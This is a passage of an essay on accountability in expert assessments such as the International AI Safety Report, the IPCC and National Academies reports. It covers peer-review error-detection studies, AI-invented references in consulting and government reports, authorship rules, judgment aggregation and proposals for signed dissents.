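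A single combined figure, like an agreed sentence, can hide a split among experts. *Sea-level projections representing the deeply uncertain contribution* keeps the experts' assessments separate and presents their divergence as "deep uncertainty", with low and high scenarios. Readers can see that the experts disagree, but this is less convenient for an official who needs one number for the height of a sea wall.

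It is also hard to hold anyone accountable for the 178 centimetres, because no expert chose that figure and so none has to defend it. The organisers can explain their rule and correct their arithmetic, but they usually publish the experts' answers without names.

### The case for agreed text

Discussion can correct errors that separate votes would leave in place. Suppose nine authors out of ten rely on a study that confused two units, and the tenth has noticed. If they send in private estimates, nine of the ten estimates in the average will contain the error, but if they meet, the tenth can explain the mistake and everyone will drop the study. In a poll, the Asia chapter's authors might well have endorsed the claim that Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035, but a short conversation with a glaciologist would have led them to remove the date.

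Authors who meet can also discover that they have been using different measures. In the sixth assessment, according to O'Reilly and colleagues, scientists who studied past warming used sea surface temperature over the oceans, while those who ran models used air temperature. They had long assumed the two were roughly equivalent. After a proposal circulated at a meeting in Vancouver in 2019, Working Group I adopted air temperature throughout its report, and Working Group III followed. If someone had just averaged the estimates from the two groups of scientists, nobody would have noticed that the average combined different quantities.

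Unlike the average of 22 private guesses, an agreed text also has authors who have heard the objections and can give their reasons. But the advantages of discussion depend on whether the one person who has noticed a mistake is in the room, speaks up and is heard. The hotel-bar meetings of the sixth assessment suggest how easily this can fail to happen.

A team can use both methods. Its members could write down their estimates before they meet, discuss and revise them, and publish the agreed sentence together with the spread of the revised estimates. This goes a little further than the advice in *Discerning Experts* that assessments should stop treating consensus as a goal and should report serious differences of opinion with the reasons for them. If ten authors put the upper limit for sea-level rise at 60 centimetres and two put it at two metres, a government planning its coastal defences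 would want to know that and to ask the two for their reasons.

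## How much independent review catches

Experts who make separate estimates can still all miss the same mistake, so outsiders also review the drafts of most assessments. How much this helps depends on how many mistakes a careful reviewer notices and whether the authors are free to ignore the comments.

The International AI Safety Report lets its authors decide which review comments to accept, unlike reports from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which are private institutions that advise the American government.

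### Review at the National Academies

A committee of experts writes each of the National Academies' main reports. Once every member is satisfied with the draft, it goes to a separate group of experts, who comment in writing. The committee sees the comments without the reviewers' names and submits a revised draft. Under the Academies' guidelines, one or two outside experts then act as "impartial arbiters of the review".

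At the National Academies, arbiters called monitors or coordinators judge whether a revised draft deals adequately with the reviewers' comments. The Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* explains that a monitor may suggest more changes or recommend the report for sign-off. The Office of Peer Review then decides whether to sign off. Nobody may release the report to the public, or even to its sponsor, until the review is complete.

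The National Academies' standing *Report Review Committee*, made up of members of the three academies, monitors the whole review system. The published rules don't specify who picks the reviewers for a particular report, but presumably the authors don't, since they don't know who the reviewers are during the review. The InterAcademy Council, which examined the IPCC in 2010, has similar rules but specifies that its co-chairs appoint both the reviewers and two monitors.

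A monitor has more power than an IPCC review editor. A monitor who read the glacier authors' admission that they had missed a reviewer's point could have held up the report. But monitors cannot write the text themselves, because every author must approve the revised draft before its release. Section writers of the International AI Safety Report do not have that veto.

The Academies keep reviewers' comments confidential even after publication and ask reviewers to delete the draft. This makes it easier for a junior researcher to criticise an eminent one. But outsiders could not trace an error through an Academies review the way two students did for the glacier paragraph, so they could not find out whether the reviewers missed it or the authors persuaded the monitor to accept it.

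The Academies also do not revise a report that has passed review, except for minor corrections of fact made "on rare occasions" soon after publication. If the evidence changes, they may start a new study. That makes sense for outdated science, but it is less clear what would happen if someone found a serious mistake two years later. The IPCC's error protocol handles that case better.

### Why reviewers do not endorse the conclusions

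The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examines whether AI could help people design biological weapons and how it could benefit biology. The US Department of Defense commissioned the report. According to its front matter, 12 committee members wrote it and nine people reviewed it, including the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London. The review was overseen by Jeffrey Skolnick and Fred Schneider, who also sits on the Report Review Committee.

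The front matter thanks the nine reviewers by name and states that the Academies did not ask them to endorse the conclusions or recommendations, and that the reviewers did not see the final draft. Responsibility for the content rests "entirely with the authoring committee and the National Academies".

A reviewer can't vouch for a sentence written after she sent in her comments. But the Academies would have good reason for the statement even if reviewers saw the final draft, because they ask reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the report answers the sponsor's question, "not whether they concur with the findings". A reviewer might think AI increases the likelihood of biological attacks much more than the committee believes, and still agree that the committee argued its case properly.

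If reviewing a report meant endorsing it, the organisers would be tempted to pick people who already agreed, and critics would refuse to take part. The statement that reviewers do not necessarily endorse the report also protects a reviewer who remains unconvinced when the monitor thinks the authors have answered her objection. The press release for the International AI Safety Report counted reviewers as authors, and would have benefited from a similar statement.

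The review was not fully independent. One of the nine reviewers, Dawn Meyerriecks, belonged to the Academies' Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, one of the three boards on the report's title page. She had not written the report and no doubt knew the subject, but a reviewer with no connection to those boards would have been more clearly independent.

### What reviewers find when someone plants errors

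Even reviewers whom the authors cannot ignore may miss mistakes. The best evidence comes from experiments at the BMJ, a British medical journal, whose staff deliberately put mistakes into papers and counted how many the reviewers reported.

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a journal was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Richard Smith, the journal's editor, reported in *Peer Review*, a 1997 editorial on the experiment, that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

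Godlee and her colleagues tested whether reviewers did better when they did not know who had written a paper, or when they had to sign their reports. They randomly divided the reviewers into five groups, and neither condition made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found. One group did not know it was part of an experiment, and its results were not significantly different either. The experiment gives no support for the idea that people check more carefully when their names are attached to the result.

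*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) examines whether training improves reviewers' work. In the study, 609 BMJ reviewers agreed to review three papers over several months. Each paper described a randomised trial and contained nine major and five minor planted errors. After the first paper, one group attended a day-long workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group got no training.

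On the second paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.96 in the workshop group and 2.13 in the control group. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the trained reviewers still found slightly more errors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Most of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

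*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the trial, reports that reviewers across all the groups found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. That is about 30% of the major errors, a little more than the 25% in Godlee's experiment. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the state of academic publishing.

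Later research has added little on training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarises a 2023 review of ten trials. Only one of them, with 418 reviewers, measured how many errors reviewers found, and it appears to be the BMJ trial again. Trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine, compared with 2.7 for untrained ones.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who took part as a reviewer, objected in a letter to Times Higher Education (Greenhalgh and Wells). She recalls that she told the BMJ the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely, but the editors never asked her to. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same. If so, the number of errors they reported understates how many they saw. Smith replied that studies of peer review have their problems, but that most reviewers still miss most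 errors.

Greenhalgh's explanation must be partly right, and Schroter and her colleagues mention the same possibility, but one of their results does not fit it. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, even though they thought the paper might be published and so had every reason to list all the faults they had noticed.

### From a manuscript to an assessment

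Reviewing a BMJ manuscript is only partly comparable to reviewing a 200-page assessment. The journal's reviewers were looking at one trial and had to say whether to publish it. An assessment's reviewers know that it will appear whatever they write, so they have no reason to stop when they find a fatal flaw. They also usually comment on the sections they know best. Both differences should help them find more errors. If five people read the same page and each independently noticed 30% of its errors, together they would notice 83%.

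But few pages get five careful readers, and the mistakes in an assessment differ from those planted in the experiments. In the experiments, all the evidence of an error was in the manuscript. If a paper describes a way of assigning patients that would bias the trial, a reviewer with the right training can see it without looking anything up. The typical mistake in an assessment is a sentence that misstates what another document found. It may read well, and a reviewer can only catch it if she already knows the source or opens it. Nobody seems to have planted errors in an assessment report and counted how many the reviewers caught, so any estimate would be a guess.

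 The true rate for an assessment could be well above or below 30%.

### Fifteen wrong references

The 2026 International AI Safety Report has 1,451 numbered references. If its writers misreported 1% of them, about 15 would be wrong. If a first round of review caught 30% of those mistakes, about ten would remain, and a second round that caught 30% of the rest would leave about seven.

Mistakes that get past the first round are probably harder to spot than the others, although the last step assumes they aren't. Suppose five of the 15 mistakes are visible on the page, such as a percentage that contradicts the next sentence, and reviewers catch 90% of these. The other ten show up only if somebody opens the source, and nobody does. The first round still catches 30% overall, or between four and five mistakes. But the second round, working in the same way, has only about half a mistake left to find,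 so about ten remain at the end instead of seven.

The general formula is:

share of mistakes missed by both rounds = (1 − p)(1 − q) + c

Here p and q are the average shares of mistakes that the two rounds catch, and c is the covariance between a mistake's chances of being caught in the two rounds. If those chances are unrelated, c is zero and the share missed is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. In the example with the unopened sources, c is 0.18 and the share missed is 67%.

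The BMJ trial gives some evidence of such shared blind spots. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomisation was biased, about twice the average rate for major errors. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. More reviewers of the same kind would mostly have repeated the complaint about randomisation.

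The value of c can also be negative. This happens when the second round is good at finding what the first one misses, and the two together then catch more than independent rounds would. In both review rounds of the International AI Safety Report, experts read drafts. The second round might add more if some of its reviewers checked a sample of sentences against their sources instead of reviewing the prose.

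At 15 minutes each, opening all 1,451 sources would take one person about nine weeks. A random sample of 100 would take 25 hours. If 15 of the 1,451 references were wrong, the sample would have about a one in three chance of missing them all, so sampling is a poor way to find individual mistakes. But if 5% were wrong, the sample would almost certainly include several, and the Chair would know that the rest needed checking.

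### References that do not exist

Language models have made invented references much more common, because a model asked for sources can produce a plausible reference to a paper that nobody wrote. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* cites an estimate in Nature that over 2.5% of academic papers published in 2025 contained at least one reference that a model may have invented, up from 0.3% in 2024.

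The best-known official case is a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. In August 2025 the Australian Financial Review reported academics' allegations that the document contained fake references and invented quotations. According to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, Deloitte told the government in September that its use of generative AI had led to errors in footnotes and the reference list. Deloitte issued a corrected version and refunded part of its fee.

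Three months after the first allegations, journalists found the same problem in a 526-page health report that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Some of the fake studies carried the names of real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Such fakes are harder for a reviewer to notice, because she may recognise a name and be reassured. The researchers would know at once that the studies were fake, but nobody had reason to show them the draft.

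| Document | Who found the errors | Who answered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte report for Australia, 2025 | Academics and a newspaper | The firm | Corrected version, partial refund |
| Deloitte report for Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025 | The Independent, a news outlet | The firm | Corrected version |
| US government report on children's health, 2025 | Journalists | White House press secretary, who blamed "formatting issues" | Revised version within hours |
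| Two reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | Researchers at a German university | The agency | Revised version of one report, with some links corrected |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, 2026 | The news site News24 | The minister | Government withdrew the draft |

Outsiders found the errors in all five cases. The five documents had got through whatever internal checks they had, although anyone could have found these mistakes by searching for a title. Internal checks may still catch other errors, because a fake reference that a colleague deletes before publication does not make the news.

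Usually an institution or its spokesperson answered, not the person who had added the references. The White House corrected its report fastest but gave the worst explanation, because a missing study is not a formatting issue. Readers needed to know whether the claims that relied on it were still true, and replacing a fake reference with a real one does not settle this. If the writer chose the claim first and looked for support afterwards, the new source may have been picked only because it agrees.

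George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, reports that 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) in one ENISA report were wrong. In South Africa's draft, at least six of 67 references (9%) were fake. These rates make the 1% in the worked example look optimistic, but they are not typical because they come from documents that became notorious for their errors.

Nobody appears to have found invented references in either AI assessment. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues thank one person, José Luis León Medina, for help with citation quality control and formatting. They also list Deloitte among the companies that reviewed the draft. Different staff presumably did that review, and there is no sign that they did it badly. Still, readers can't tell from a company's name how carefully anyone there checked the references.

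### What software can check

A program can check whether a cited work exists much faster than a person can. In 2026 the company GPTZero checked a report by the consulting firm KPMG on AI agents and concluded that only five of its 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI*. Some of the other 40 referred to real works but had garbled titles or the wrong authors. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it gains from alarming results, but anyone can check this one by looking up the citations.

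George writes that programs for detecting AI-written text do well on some measures but remain imperfect. Even a perfect detector would not show whether an assessment's sources exist and support its claims, which reviewers need to know whoever or whatever wrote the text. A section writer could use a model to polish an accurate paragraph, or misread a study without using one.

Models are also least dependable on subjects with the fewest human reviewers. George describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date, invented about one in five of its citations and did worse on specialised topics than on well-known ones. Newer models may well invent fewer, but anyone using one to check an assessment's references would still want to test it on a list with known errors, as the BMJ tested its reviewers.

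Checking whether a real source supports a sentence is harder to automate. The program needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall, and must detect differences as small as the one between "reliably" and "80% of the time". But it can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose a program caught 90% of the 15 misreported references and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. It would produce about 85 warnings, roughly one in six of them justified. A person could check those in about 21 hours, whereas checking every reference would take nine weeks.

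Using a program to compare every sentence with its source would also help with shared blind spots, because expert readers mostly don't do this. It would not help much with a claim that every source gets wrong or an important study that the writers left out, which an expert in the field is far more likely to notice.

### What a reviewer can fairly answer for

If reviewers working normally miss about 70% of serious errors, missing one is weak evidence of carelessness. It would be unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for a false sentence just because she read a draft containing it. It would be even less fair if the authors added the sentence after her review or kept it over her objection.

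It is fair to ask a reviewer to declare her interests, comment honestly on the parts she agreed to review, and report any serious problem she notices. She should also say what she did not check. "I read the section on biological risks and opened four of its sources" is much more useful to a chapter lead than a general remark that the section seems sound. If she says she opened a source that turns out not to exist, she owes an explanation.

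*A government used AI to write its AI regulations* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that after South Africa withdrew its AI policy, the minister promised consequences for "those responsible for drafting and quality assurance". That is fair to quality reviewers who were asked to verify the bibliography, since they failed to do so, but not to any who were asked only whether the proposed AI ethics board was a good idea.

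The person who judges the replies to reviewers' comments bears more responsibility than the reviewers do. At the National Academies, a monitor sees each comment and the revised text and can refuse to recommend release, so she should be able to explain why she accepted an inadequate reply. Because the comments are confidential, she and the Academies' staff may be the only people outside the committee who can explain it.

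The organiser of a review is responsible for what no reviewer checked. If all the reviewers read the text and none opened the sources, no individual reviewer did anything wrong, but the organiser could have asked one of them to check the sources.

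## Proposals for assigning responsibility among many authors

Reviewers can fairly answer only for what they checked, so most of the responsibility for a false sentence stays with the authors. Medical editors have written rules for dividing that responsibility among authors, and philosophers have proposed alternatives. These proposals differ most clearly over who must reply when an outsider challenges a sentence. One reader, for example, objected that the "novices" in a laboratory test of AI models had biology degrees.

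### Every author answers for the whole text

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes rules that medical journals use to decide who counts as an author. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

1. She contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
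2. She drafted the text or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. She approved the final version.
4. She agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

The committee added the fourth condition in 2013. Some authors had answered questions about misconduct by saying that they hadn't worked on the part of the study in question, so the editors should "ask someone else" (ICMJE 2013).

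The committee accepts that most authors can't take part in everything, so being "accountable for all aspects" does not mean that every author must be able to defend every line. In its example, a clinician who helped design a study and cared for the patients does not have to check the statistics herself, but she must have confidence in the statistician, know that he did the analysis, and make sure somebody settles any question about it. Hardwig could have accepted this rule, because it allows authors to depend on one another but not to ignore a complaint.

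The reader with the objection about biology degrees would write first to the corresponding author, who handles communication with the journal and should be available to respond to criticism after publication. The committee also recommends that editors send copies of all correspondence to every author. If the corresponding author did not reply, any of the other authors would have to find the colleague who knew about the degrees.

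When 34 people share a duty, each can easily leave it to the others. *Revise the ICMJE Recommendations regarding authorship responsibility!* (2018) also objects that the fourth condition makes it unclear who is responsible in cases of misconduct. A defender could reply that the condition requires authors to help investigate a fraud but doesn't make them guilty of it.

The committee asks authors in large groups to have "full confidence in the accuracy and integrity" of one another's work, which is harder to defend. Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, read this as a demand for unanimity and suspect that working scientists ignore it as unrealistic. The Council of Science Editors, in *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, calls the committee's four conditions "not always practical" now that papers draw on more disciplines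 and on paid writers.

The medical rules would shorten the International AI Safety Report's author list by moving panel members who gave only technical feedback to the acknowledgements. The editors would want these members' written permission, because readers may take an acknowledgement as an endorsement. The rules would also give section writers more power, because anyone who did substantial work must have the chance to approve the final version. The Chair could not overrule a writer and still list her as an author without her consent.

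### Why a chatbot cannot be an author

The same rules bar chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. A language model can draft text and analyse data, so it might seem to meet the first two conditions. But nobody could hold it accountable for the work, even if it generated a statement agreeing to be.

A model can explain a sentence on request, but the explanation may have little to do with how the sentence came about. Even if the model could edit the published file, it would have no authority over the content. It also has no job or professional reputation to lose. Better models would write more accurate paragraphs, but accuracy alone would not give them authority or anything to lose, so the committee's reason would still apply.

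People are responsible for whatever they publish with a model's help. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. It also tells reviewers and editors not to upload a manuscript to a system that may not keep it confidential, unless the authors agree.

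A section writer who let a model draft the paragraph about novices would have to answer readers' questions about it as if she had written it herself. Saying that a chatbot wrote it would be no better than telling the reader to ask someone else. Disclosing the model's use would still help, because the chapter lead would know which references to check first.

### Declared contributions and a guarantor

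In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that medical journals replace authors with contributors. Each paper would state what every contributor had done. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who had organised and overseen the project, taken extra care to check it, and were prepared to answer for all of it. The BMJ adopted the idea, making contributors fully responsible for their own part and requiring at least one guarantor for the whole.

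The reader would now write to the person who declared that she worked on the laboratory tests, and to the guarantor if that person didn't reply. This is quicker than asking everybody, and it makes one person responsible for chasing a reply.

A guarantor has to check the work to qualify for the role, whereas the rules of the International AI Safety Report make the Chair responsible without listing what he must check. He may well do everything a guarantor would. No guarantor could open all 1,451 references, but she could show that somebody had opened a sample and that she knew who drafted and approved each section.

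An early worry about the proposal was that calling everyone a contributor would make it even harder to see who was responsible. The ICMJE kept the word "author", though it now strongly encourages journals to publish each person's contributions. It points out that such statements do not settle how much work makes someone an author.

Many journals now describe contributions with CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles such as "software", "supervision" and "writing – original draft". This works well for laboratory papers, where people do different jobs. In an assessment, 24 people might be listed under "writing – original draft", and the reader would not know which of them wrote about novices. CRediT also has no role for a guarantor.

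Journals ask for author contribution statements on the assumption that assigning responsibility requires separating the contributions. In *Rethinking the Value of Author Contribution Statements*, Andersen and Wray (2023) argue that this assumption conflicts with research teams' own practices, citing how teams respond to retractions. They may be right about blame, but a team can accept blame jointly and still tell readers which member knows about a particular claim.

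The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks that clearer definitions of authorship will not help, because its norms conflict with one another. His example, in an article for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science called *Against Authorship*, is a researcher who contributes an important analysis to a paper but disagrees with its conclusion. She must either sign the paper and pretend to agree or lose the credit for her work. He would replace authorship with four roles that different people can hold: contributor, writer, spokesperson and guarantor.

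This would suit assessments, which already divide the work in much the same way. The co-chairs of the UN Panel, for example, act as its spokespersons. If that were their only role, nobody would assume they had also checked the references, and the Panel would have to decide who should.

### Collaborations in which nobody can vouch for the result

Contribution statements and guarantors depend on somebody being able to find out how each part of a result came about. The philosophers Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla argued in 2014 that nobody can do this in some very large collaborations, where people at many sites and from several disciplines each produce a piece of the result.

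All researchers have to decide when evidence is good enough, and the decision depends partly on which mistake they would regret more. Suppose 20 hospitals test a drug. A doctor at one hospital worries about missing a side effect, so she records every headache, while a doctor at another worries about losing a useful drug and records only the severe ones. The person who writes the paper receives a total that mixes these standards in a way nobody chose, so nobody can say which standard it reflects.

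Winsberg and his two colleagues propose describing the collaboration as carefully as the experiment, including who makes which judgements, what interests and values they bring, and how these could affect the result. In a later paper, *Making an Author in Radically Collaborative Research*, they looked for ways to make authorship accountable when it is hard to track who did what.

Replying to a similar worry about values, Bright and colleagues point out that a single author also leaves most of her value judgements out of the text. If she tried to justify each one, her justifications would rest on further judgements, and she would never finish. But she can usually answer questions about a particular judgement. In a huge collaboration, the person who made the judgement may have left, and the others may not know that one was made.

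An assessment with 34 writers is much smaller than that, and someone on the team surely knows why a section uses the word "novice". Problems are more likely to come from the studies the section draws on. If five evaluators each defined "novice" differently and a section writer averaged their results, nobody could interpret the average. The writer can avoid this by reporting each result separately, with its definition.

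### The group itself answers

Philip Pettit and Christian List argue that a well-organised group can be an agent and be responsible for what it does. On Pettit's account, to be responsible the group must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge them, and have enough control to act on its judgement. A panel that can debate, adopt and revise a report seems to meet these conditions.

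Pettit and List argue that "the panel thinks" is not just shorthand for what most members think. Their main evidence is the discursive dilemma, a problem from the theory of judgment aggregation. Grossi and Pigozzi describe this theory in *Judgment Aggregation* (2014) as the study of how to combine individual opinions on logically connected issues into one collective stance.

Suppose three panel members vote on an AI model. They agree that it is dangerous if it has a certain capability and its safeguards fail, and not otherwise.

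| Member | The model has the capability | The safeguards fail | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's views are consistent, the majority views on the three points are not consistent with each other. If the panel prints them, the report will state that the model has the capability, that the safeguards fail, and that the model is not dangerous, a combination no member believes.

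The panel could vote only on the first two statements and deduce the third. The report would then call the model dangerous, though two of the three members think it isn't. Ana agrees with every word, but her opinion does not explain why the text reads as it does. Ben and Chen both disagree with her about the danger, and the first two statements passed only because Ben supported one and Chen the other.

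The panel could instead vote only on whether the model is dangerous and report that it is not. If a reader asked why, Ben would say that the safeguards work and Chen would say that the model lacks the capability, but a majority of the panel rejects each of those reasons.

With more premises, the report can even contain a conclusion that nobody accepts. If "attackers can get access to the model" is added as a third premise, each member might reject a different one of the three premises. Every premise then passes by two votes to one, so the report's conclusion is that the model is dangerous, although all three members think it isn't. Pettit gives a similar example, in which workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure.

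Large panels face the same problem. If a share q of the members accepts each of two premises, and their opinions on the two are unrelated, then about q² accept both. If q is 60%, a majority accepts each premise, but only 36% accept the conclusion that requires both. This conflict occurs whenever q is between 50% and about 71%. In practice the range is probably narrower, because people who worry about a model's capabilities tend to doubt its safeguards too.

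List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure lets a panel count all members equally, hold all statements to the same standard of support, and still produce a complete and consistent set of judgements whatever the members think.

One proposal is to let specialists decide the questions in their own subject. The physicist Carlo Rubbia told his team that people working on one aspect of an experiment had "more weight" on it than the others. Bright and colleagues reply that an expert should persuade her colleagues with reasons, not win because she is the expert. They add that giving experts the final say does not always prevent contradictions.

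Bright and colleagues would let the majority decide each proposition and publish nothing if the result is contradictory. That is reasonable for a journal article, which can wait, but less practical for the UN Panel, which must report to governments every year. A panel could leave out the conclusion about danger, but readers would draw it themselves from the two premises, even though most members reject it. Publishing the votes would be better, because readers could see that only one member in three accepts both premises.

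On Pettit and List's view, the panel owes a reply to a reader who asks about a sentence in its report, but it can reply only through a person. That person needs a record of how the panel reached the sentence. Without one, she can offer only her own opinion, which may differ from the panel's reason for including the sentence.

Group responsibility may also make it too easy for members to avoid their own, especially when, as on the UN Panel, nobody is expected to endorse every point. Pettit and List answer that the group's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility rather than replacing it. Members are still responsible for how they designed the procedure, how they voted and what they did in the group's name. But this helps a reader who writes to the panel only if the panel has also decided which member will reply.

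Hosseini, Holcombe and colleagues (2024) report that more papers are being signed with a group's name, and note that this can ease disputes over whom to list and in what order. The medical editors allow a group name but require the corresponding author to identify the members who take responsibility as authors.

### Publishing what one does not believe

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that scientists may properly publish a conclusion even if it is false, the total evidence does not support it, and they do not believe it.

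Their main example is the physicist William Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consisted mainly of pairs of oppositely charged particles. This was false, and Bragg knew of experiments by Charles Barkla that counted against it. In a private letter of 1910, he called the theory the best model available and wrote that he had "no right to claim more".

His papers were still useful. Bragg worked with high-energy X-rays, which behaved like particles, and Barkla with lower-energy ones, which behaved like waves. The conflict between their results led physicists to discover that the way they produced X-rays affected their energy. Both men later won Nobel Prizes.

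From this and other evidence, Dang and Bright conclude that science needs people to defend different ideas before anyone knows which is right. If researchers published only what the total evidence supported, they would have to withhold many surprising results. A good system also cannot depend on researchers being too ignorant or arrogant to notice how often papers like theirs turn out to be wrong.

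They propose a weaker rule. An author may publish a conclusion if she would be justified in believing it given only the evidence from her own properly conducted study and from the literature her field expects her to have read. A challenger could then ask her to defend her methods and her reading, but not to show that the conclusion is true.

Journalists and officials also read scientific papers, and many will take a confident conclusion at face value. Dang and Bright answer that readers should treat papers as claims made under special rules. That is a lot to ask of officials, which is one reason governments commission assessments.

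Dang and Bright do not extend the argument to assessments. They write that statements aimed at policymakers are "properly held to a different standard", and give the IPCC's reports as their example. A section writer therefore cannot answer the reader who asked about biology degrees by saying she never believed the sentence. She also has to weigh any bold conclusion she takes from a paper against all the other evidence, which the paper's author did not have to do.

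Bright and colleagues' majority rule, proposed for scientific papers, lets people sign a text containing claims they reject, as long as most of the authors support each claim. They confirm that at least two of the three of them support every proposition in their own article. When a paper has only two authors, both must agree. They therefore criticize a famous 1979 paper on evolution by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, because Lewontin later indicated that he did not fully agree with its more polemical sections, which Gould had written.

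Majority support would be a sensible minimum for an assessment's main findings. But it would not show readers which writers had read the studies, and Bright and colleagues leave open who should answer for errors.

### Named sections, published replies and signed dissents

The simplest reform would be to name two or three people for each section, together with the chapter lead who approved it. A reader with a question about a laboratory study could then write to someone who had read it. The chapter lead should be named because a lead or the Chair may have rewritten a paragraph, and the section writer should not have to defend it alone.

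The main drawback of naming writers is that it exposes them to pressure. Critics made one chapter lead's summer miserable in 1996, and a writer today could also face abuse online. Someone who hoped to work for an AI company might soften a finding about it or decline to write the section. The people most willing to be named might be those with secure jobs or strong opinions, and relying on them could make the report less balanced.

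The secretariat could reduce the pressure by keeping the names in a private register and promising that the responsible writer will answer every serious question within, say, 30 days. It would forward each question and publish the reply. Readers would have to trust the secretariat to ask the right person, but they would get an explanation from someone who had read the evidence.

Publishing the review comments and the authors' replies, as the IPCC does, would let readers check whether a reviewer had already raised their point. Replying to 2,000 comments at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, or roughly five hours for each of 34 writers. Difficult comments would take much longer, but writers should spend time on those in any case. The team could publish the comments and replies a month after the report to avoid delaying it.

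Reviewers might be less frank if their comments were public, though leaving out individuals' names would help. Companies and governments have less claim to anonymity. Some companies might refuse to comment if they were named, and the report would then lose some factual corrections.

A signed dissent would let an author record that she rejects a particular sentence, and why. The International AI Safety Report's rules already allow this for panel members, but not for section writers. Dissents would also make the remaining signatures more informative. Bright and colleagues describe how, in 2008, nearly a third of the roughly 600 physicists on an experiment at the American laboratory Fermilab refused to sign a paper reporting possible signs of new particles. Readers could see from the missing names that many of the people closest to the data were unconvinced, but could not see why.

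In the case of the three panel members, Ben and Chen would each dissent from a report that called the model dangerous. Their dissents would show the reader that they doubted different things. If every member announced a dissent from the same conclusion, the panel would learn before publication that none of them believed it. To find such conflicts earlier, the panel could ask members to vote on a list of its central claims, as Bright and colleagues suggest for papers.

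Dissents also have drawbacks. A member can threaten one to win a concession, and negotiating over it can delay the report. Lobbyists will quote a single dissent more often than the finding it opposes. Members who are too busy or too junior to write one will appear to agree with everything. A panel could reduce these problems by setting a firm deadline and requiring each dissent to be short, identify the sentence it disputes and give evidence. A 100-word footnote would be long enough for Ben to explain why he thinks the safeguards work.
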